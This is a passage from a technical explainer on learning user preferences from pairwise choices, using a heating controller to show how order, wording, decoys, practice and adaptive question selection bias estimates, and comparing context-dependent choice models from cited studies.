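P(warmer) = ½ × 1/(1 + exp(−β(gap + 0.4))) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(−β(gap − 0.4)))

At a gap of zero the average is 50%, so the price at which the user is indifferent stays at 10 euros for five hours. At a gap of 1 euro the user chooses the warmer policy 72.4% of the time instead of 73.1%. Because the curve is slightly flatter, a learner that ignores order will underestimate β by about 4%, but it will learn the right value of an hour. Varying the order requires no extra questions and no knowledge of how large the push is, so a designer has little reason to measure the push first.

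The controller has to vary the order within each user's questions. If it gives every user one fixed layout, chosen at random, half of them will get an estimate of 2.08 euros an hour for five-hour offers and the other half 1.92, so the average across users will be correct even though every individual estimate is wrong.

Strict alternation can fail too, because an adaptive controller may also alternate between high and low prices. If the warmer policy came first in every offer at 11 euros and second in every offer at 9, the learned value would still be 2 euros, but β would appear to be 0.6 instead of 1. Shuffling the two orders within each successive pair of questions keeps them balanced without tying them to the price.

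The cancellation also requires that coming first help both policies equally. If it is worth 50 cents to the warmer policy but only 30 cents to the cooler one, random order leaves an average bias of about 10 cents towards the warmer policy.

### Why other context effects don't cancel

Swapping two options reverses an order effect because the favoured position then helps the other option, but no equivalent swap reverses a wording effect. Suppose a user is indifferent to five extra hours at 10.60 euros when the controller states the cost per week, and at 9.80 when it states the cost per year. Using both wordings equally often gives about 10.20, but that average depends on which wordings the designer thought of, and a third could change it. If every wording makes warmth sound attractive, varying them cannot bring the estimate back to 10.

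Decoys are a little easier to handle, since a planner can add one for each option, but their effects won't necessarily be equal. In the 1982 experiment, one type of decoy raised the target's share by 13 percentage points and another by only 4.

The effect of earlier questions is the hardest for an adaptive system to handle, because their prices change how users judge later offers, whichever policy comes first. Starting half the users with high prices and half with low ones would balance the contrast across users, but each user would still see only one sequence, and the controller acts on that user's own estimate.

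### Varying the size of the trade-off

A push that random order can't cancel may still be separable from the weight if it is worth the same amount in every offer. Suppose a wording adds 0.4 euros to the appeal of the warmer policy. The user is then indifferent to one extra hour at 2.40 euros and to ten extra hours at 20.40. The price of indifference follows a straight line:

price of indifference = w × q + push

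The slope between the two offers is (20.40 − 2.40)/(10 − 1) = 2, the true value in euros per hour. The line through them meets the price axis at 0.40 euros, which is the push, and the designer doesn't need to know what causes the push to calculate either number.

The slope estimate is less precise than an estimate from ten-hour offers alone. With the answers split equally between the two sizes, it needs about five times as many answers to reach the same standard error. The two methods have the same typical total error at about 100 answers. With fewer, a designer does better to use only ten-hour offers, despite their 4-cent bias.

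The method fails if context changes the weight itself, as in the earlier cold-mornings example. The user is then indifferent at 2.08 euros for one hour and at 20.80 for ten. The slope is 2.08 and the estimated push is zero, so the record looks free of context effects even though the learned value is wrong. Comparing sizes cannot detect the error, because a person who really values an hour at 2.08 euros would give the same answers.

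It can also indicate a push where there is none, for example when the first extra hour is worth more to the user than the tenth. Someone who values q hours at 2.44q − 0.04q² euros is also indifferent at 2.40 euros for one hour and 20.40 for ten, with no influence from context. Asking about a third size can distinguish the two explanations. For five hours, this user is indifferent at 11.20 euros, whereas a constant push would imply 10.40.

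### Practice questions

People may need practice before their answers settle. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, review evidence that first choices in an unfamiliar setting can be unstable and may not reflect what people later prefer. They suggest that a learning algorithm could ignore some early answers, or give older answers less weight than recent ones.

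How much practice is enough is less clear. In a study that Keswani and colleagues draw on, participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons a day on ten days. For many participants, the weights on features such as years waiting or life gained still varied significantly from day to day, so a few warm-up questions would not have made them stable. On some repeated comparisons, participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time, and they did so more often on comparisons they found difficult.

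Practice can also create the preference that later answers seem to confirm. In the experiments by Simonson and Tversky and by Shen and Liu, described above, previous questions changed people's later choices. More consistent answers after practice therefore don't necessarily mean that the user's preferences have been measured more accurately. For example, if all the practice questions offer heating at 3 euros an hour, users may become very consistent about that rate because they learned it from the controller's questions.

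Practice offers should therefore contain no decoys and should spread their prices evenly over the plausible range, for example from 1 to 3 euros an hour. They should also come from a fixed list so that the designer can safely discard the answers, because discarding answers that helped to select later questions leads to selection bias. With only 15 questions, using five for practice raises the standard error by 22%, which may well outweigh the benefit of more stable answers.

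### Letting the weights depend on the menu

The model of the answers has to include the context effects that remain after these steps. Position is the easiest to add. Clayton and colleagues point out that most researchers ignore which candidate appears on the left, although an analyst can code it as one more attribute of the pair. For the heating controller, this means adding an unknown b to the gap when the warmer policy comes first and subtracting it when the warmer policy comes second. Because the order varies, the controller can estimate b along with the value of an hour, and it no longer underestimates β.

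A more general model lets the whole menu alter the weights. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, call theirs the linear context logit:

P(i) is proportional to exp((θ + A x̄)ᵀ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list of features of option i, x̄ is the average of xᵢ over all options on the menu, and θ is the list of base weights. The matrix A describes the context effects. Its entry in row p and column q is the change in the weight of feature p when the menu's average on feature q rises by one unit. If A is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary logistic choice model.

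Suppose each euro of average extra cost on the menu raises the value of an hour by 2 cents, and all other entries of A are zero. The controller offers five extra hours for 10 euros against no extra hours at no cost. The average extra cost is 5 euros, so an hour is worth 2.10 euros and the warmer policy is ahead by 50 cents. Adding the decoy, five hours for 13 euros, raises the average to 7.67 euros and the value of an hour to 2.15 euros, so the warmer policy is now ahead by 77 cents.

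Standard convex optimization finds the best-fitting values of θ and A. In existing data sets, Tomlinson and Benson found that people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings, and that people who saw oilier kinds of sushi were more averse to oiliness. They stress that these are correlations. People who want luxury may search for it and so see more hotels with high ratings, in which case the menu reflects their taste without changing it.

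A single user rarely gives enough answers for this model. With d features it has d² + d unknowns, which is 6 for two features and 110 for ten. Pairs bring a further problem. When A is symmetric, the gap between options x and y works out as:

gap = (θᵀx + ½ xᵀAx) − (θᵀy + ½ yᵀAy)

Each bracket depends on only one option, so the formula also describes a user who is unaffected by context but values each extra hour more or less than the last. The controller can't distinguish this user from one who is affected by context, no matter how many pairs it offers. It would need to offer menus of different sizes, where a third option changes the average without changing the pair.

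### A model of noisy comparisons

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, start from a theory of why context matters. In their model, the user has a stable utility function but observes each option's utility with random noise. The user also compares two options at a time on each attribute and judges, with occasional errors, which is higher or whether they are about equal. The user then combines both kinds of evidence and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

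The model produces a decoy effect for much the same reason as Shubatt and Yang's model does. The attribute comparisons show that the warmer policy beats the decoy, which raises the warmer policy's expected utility.

Calculating the choice probabilities exactly would take too long, because the learner has to average over everything the user might have perceived. De Peuter and colleagues therefore train two neural networks on simulated users, one to estimate the expected utilities and one to predict the choices. They also build a combined version, in which the menu can shift the weights as in the linear context logit.

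They compared the models on four sets of human choices: hotels, voting districts (people judged which of two was more compact), alternative-fuel cars, and rental properties. The first four columns of figures show each model's error in predicting choices it was not trained on, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the learned weights reproduced separate rankings of districts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

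| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Properties | Agreement with district rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 573 | 3,432 | 7,414 | 103,669 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit | 553 | 3,305 | 7,290 | 100,683 | 0.29 |
| Noisy comparisons | 536 | 3,371 | 7,322 | 100,450 | 0.62 |
| Noisy comparisons with linear context | 536 | 3,276 | 7,345 | 99,147 | 0.53 |

An agreement of 0.62 means that the model put about 81% of the pairs of districts in the same order as the people who ranked them, compared with 58% for Bradley-Terry. The districts came in pairs, so the advantage doesn't depend on menus of three. The linear context logit predicted the district choices better than the noisy-comparison model did, but its weights agreed much less with the rankings, so a designer who picks a model by its predictions alone could choose the one with the worse weights.

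The figure of 0.62 depends on strong assumptions about the noise, which De Peuter and colleagues tuned on one of the six rankings used in the test. Without those assumptions, the agreement was −0.17 for the noisy-comparison model and −0.36 for the linear context logit, both worse than plain Bradley-Terry. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness and that the more flexible models fitted these differences as context effects. A controller that pools answers from users with different tastes could make the same error.

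The test closest to a working preference learner used the property data, in which 75 people had each answered between 530 and 1,060 questions. For each person, the program repeatedly selected the recorded question with the highest information gain, revealed the answer and updated its estimates, stopping after 25 questions. Both versions of the noisy-comparison model predicted the person's remaining choices significantly better than the other models after every question (p < 0.01). The linear context logit had predicted almost as well when trained on all the data, but 25 answers were too few to train it well.

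These people had answered the questions before the program selected any, so the test leaves out the contrast effects that an adaptive sequence might cause. The original experimenters had also designed the property menus to span the range of decoy effects, which favours a model with those effects built in. The model's advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary menus.

On the car data, the linear context logit did best, although its lead over the noisy-comparison model was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues attribute this to the small number of distinct menus available to train their networks. Their model works only for menus of a fixed size, and fitting it can require up to 50 attempts from different starting points. It also does not account for the effects of order or wording.

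### Attention and higher-order effects

Newer models relax the linear form. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that splits an option's utility into its own value, the effect of each other option, the joint effect of each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy effect is a boost from one other option, while the pull towards a middle option is a joint effect of two others, one at each extreme. The number of layers limits how large a group of options the network can model jointly, so a designer with little data can include only the effects of single options.

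DeepHalo is structured so that the order of the options cannot affect its predictions. Ignoring order is reasonable for studying how menus affect choice, but the stocking experiment and the Stack Exchange data show that order does affect choice. A system that uses such a model still has to randomize the order.

Another line of work models attention to separate attributes. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule that scores each option by its rank on every attribute, weighted by the attention that attribute receives. With three options, the ranks earn one half, one third and one sixth. Suppose comfort and cost get equal attention, and the decoy is slightly less comfortable than the warmer policy and also costs more. The rule then produces a decoy effect, because adding the decoy changes the odds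 between the warmer and cooler policies from 1:1 to 5:4. But it also gives the decoy a quarter of all choices, compared with about 2% in the 1982 experiment. And because only ranks count, a decoy that cost one cent more would have the same effect as one that cost 3 euros more. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the attention levels from choices, but only by seeing how people choose when a single attribute applies. The controller would therefore have to ask about comfort alone or cost alone, and such questions involve no trade-off.

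In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) deliberately direct the person's attention. Their robot first learns from demonstrations and works out which features the person neglected, then asks preference queries and tells the person to concentrate on those features. The answer model has a separate precision for each feature in each query, set to zero for features the request leaves out. In a study with 12 participants and a simulated arm carrying a mug, these requests improved the learned weights after ten queries (p < 0.001) and made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002).

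Participants in that study knew the objectives and had seen examples of good behaviour, so the robot was recovering a given standard rather than their own trade-offs. When the aim is to learn trade-offs, directing attention can defeat the purpose. A heating user who obeyed a request to think only about comfort would choose the warmer policy at any price, so the answer could not be used to estimate the value of an hour in euros. Merker and colleagues' simulations showed a milder form of this problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant said they "liked balancing" the features themselves.

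### What active selection loses when the model is wrong

No model will capture every context effect, so it matters how much the remaining ones reduce an adaptive learner's accuracy. Keswani and colleagues simulated people making moral choices and compared random questions with two active methods. One asks the question nearest to its current dividing line between the two answers, much like uncertainty sampling, and the other uses information gain. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers then measured how many of 1,000 new choices the learner predicted correctly.

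In one set of simulations, people decided by if-then rules while the learner assumed a weighted sum. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, information gain was marginally better after 30 questions. The advantage of active selection shrank as people used more features that the learner couldn't see. Small departures from the model did less harm, and both active methods still beat random questions if only a few features interacted.

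When preferences changed after 20 or 30 answers in sessions with ten features, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions based on outdated answers. With five features, the information-gain method usually recovered.

The most relevant comparison for close calls is between two kinds of noise. In one simulation, people computed the utility gap correctly and then added a random error, so most of their mistakes fell near indifference. Choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing them at random, even when this noise was large. In the other simulation, people's weights varied randomly from one question to the next, and active selection had almost no advantage at any level of noise. Random error on close calls is therefore a weak reason to avoid asking them, but weights that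 shift between questions remove most of the reason to choose questions adaptively. However, the simulated shifts averaged out to zero. A wording that always favours warmth would also bias the estimate, whether the questions were chosen actively or at random.
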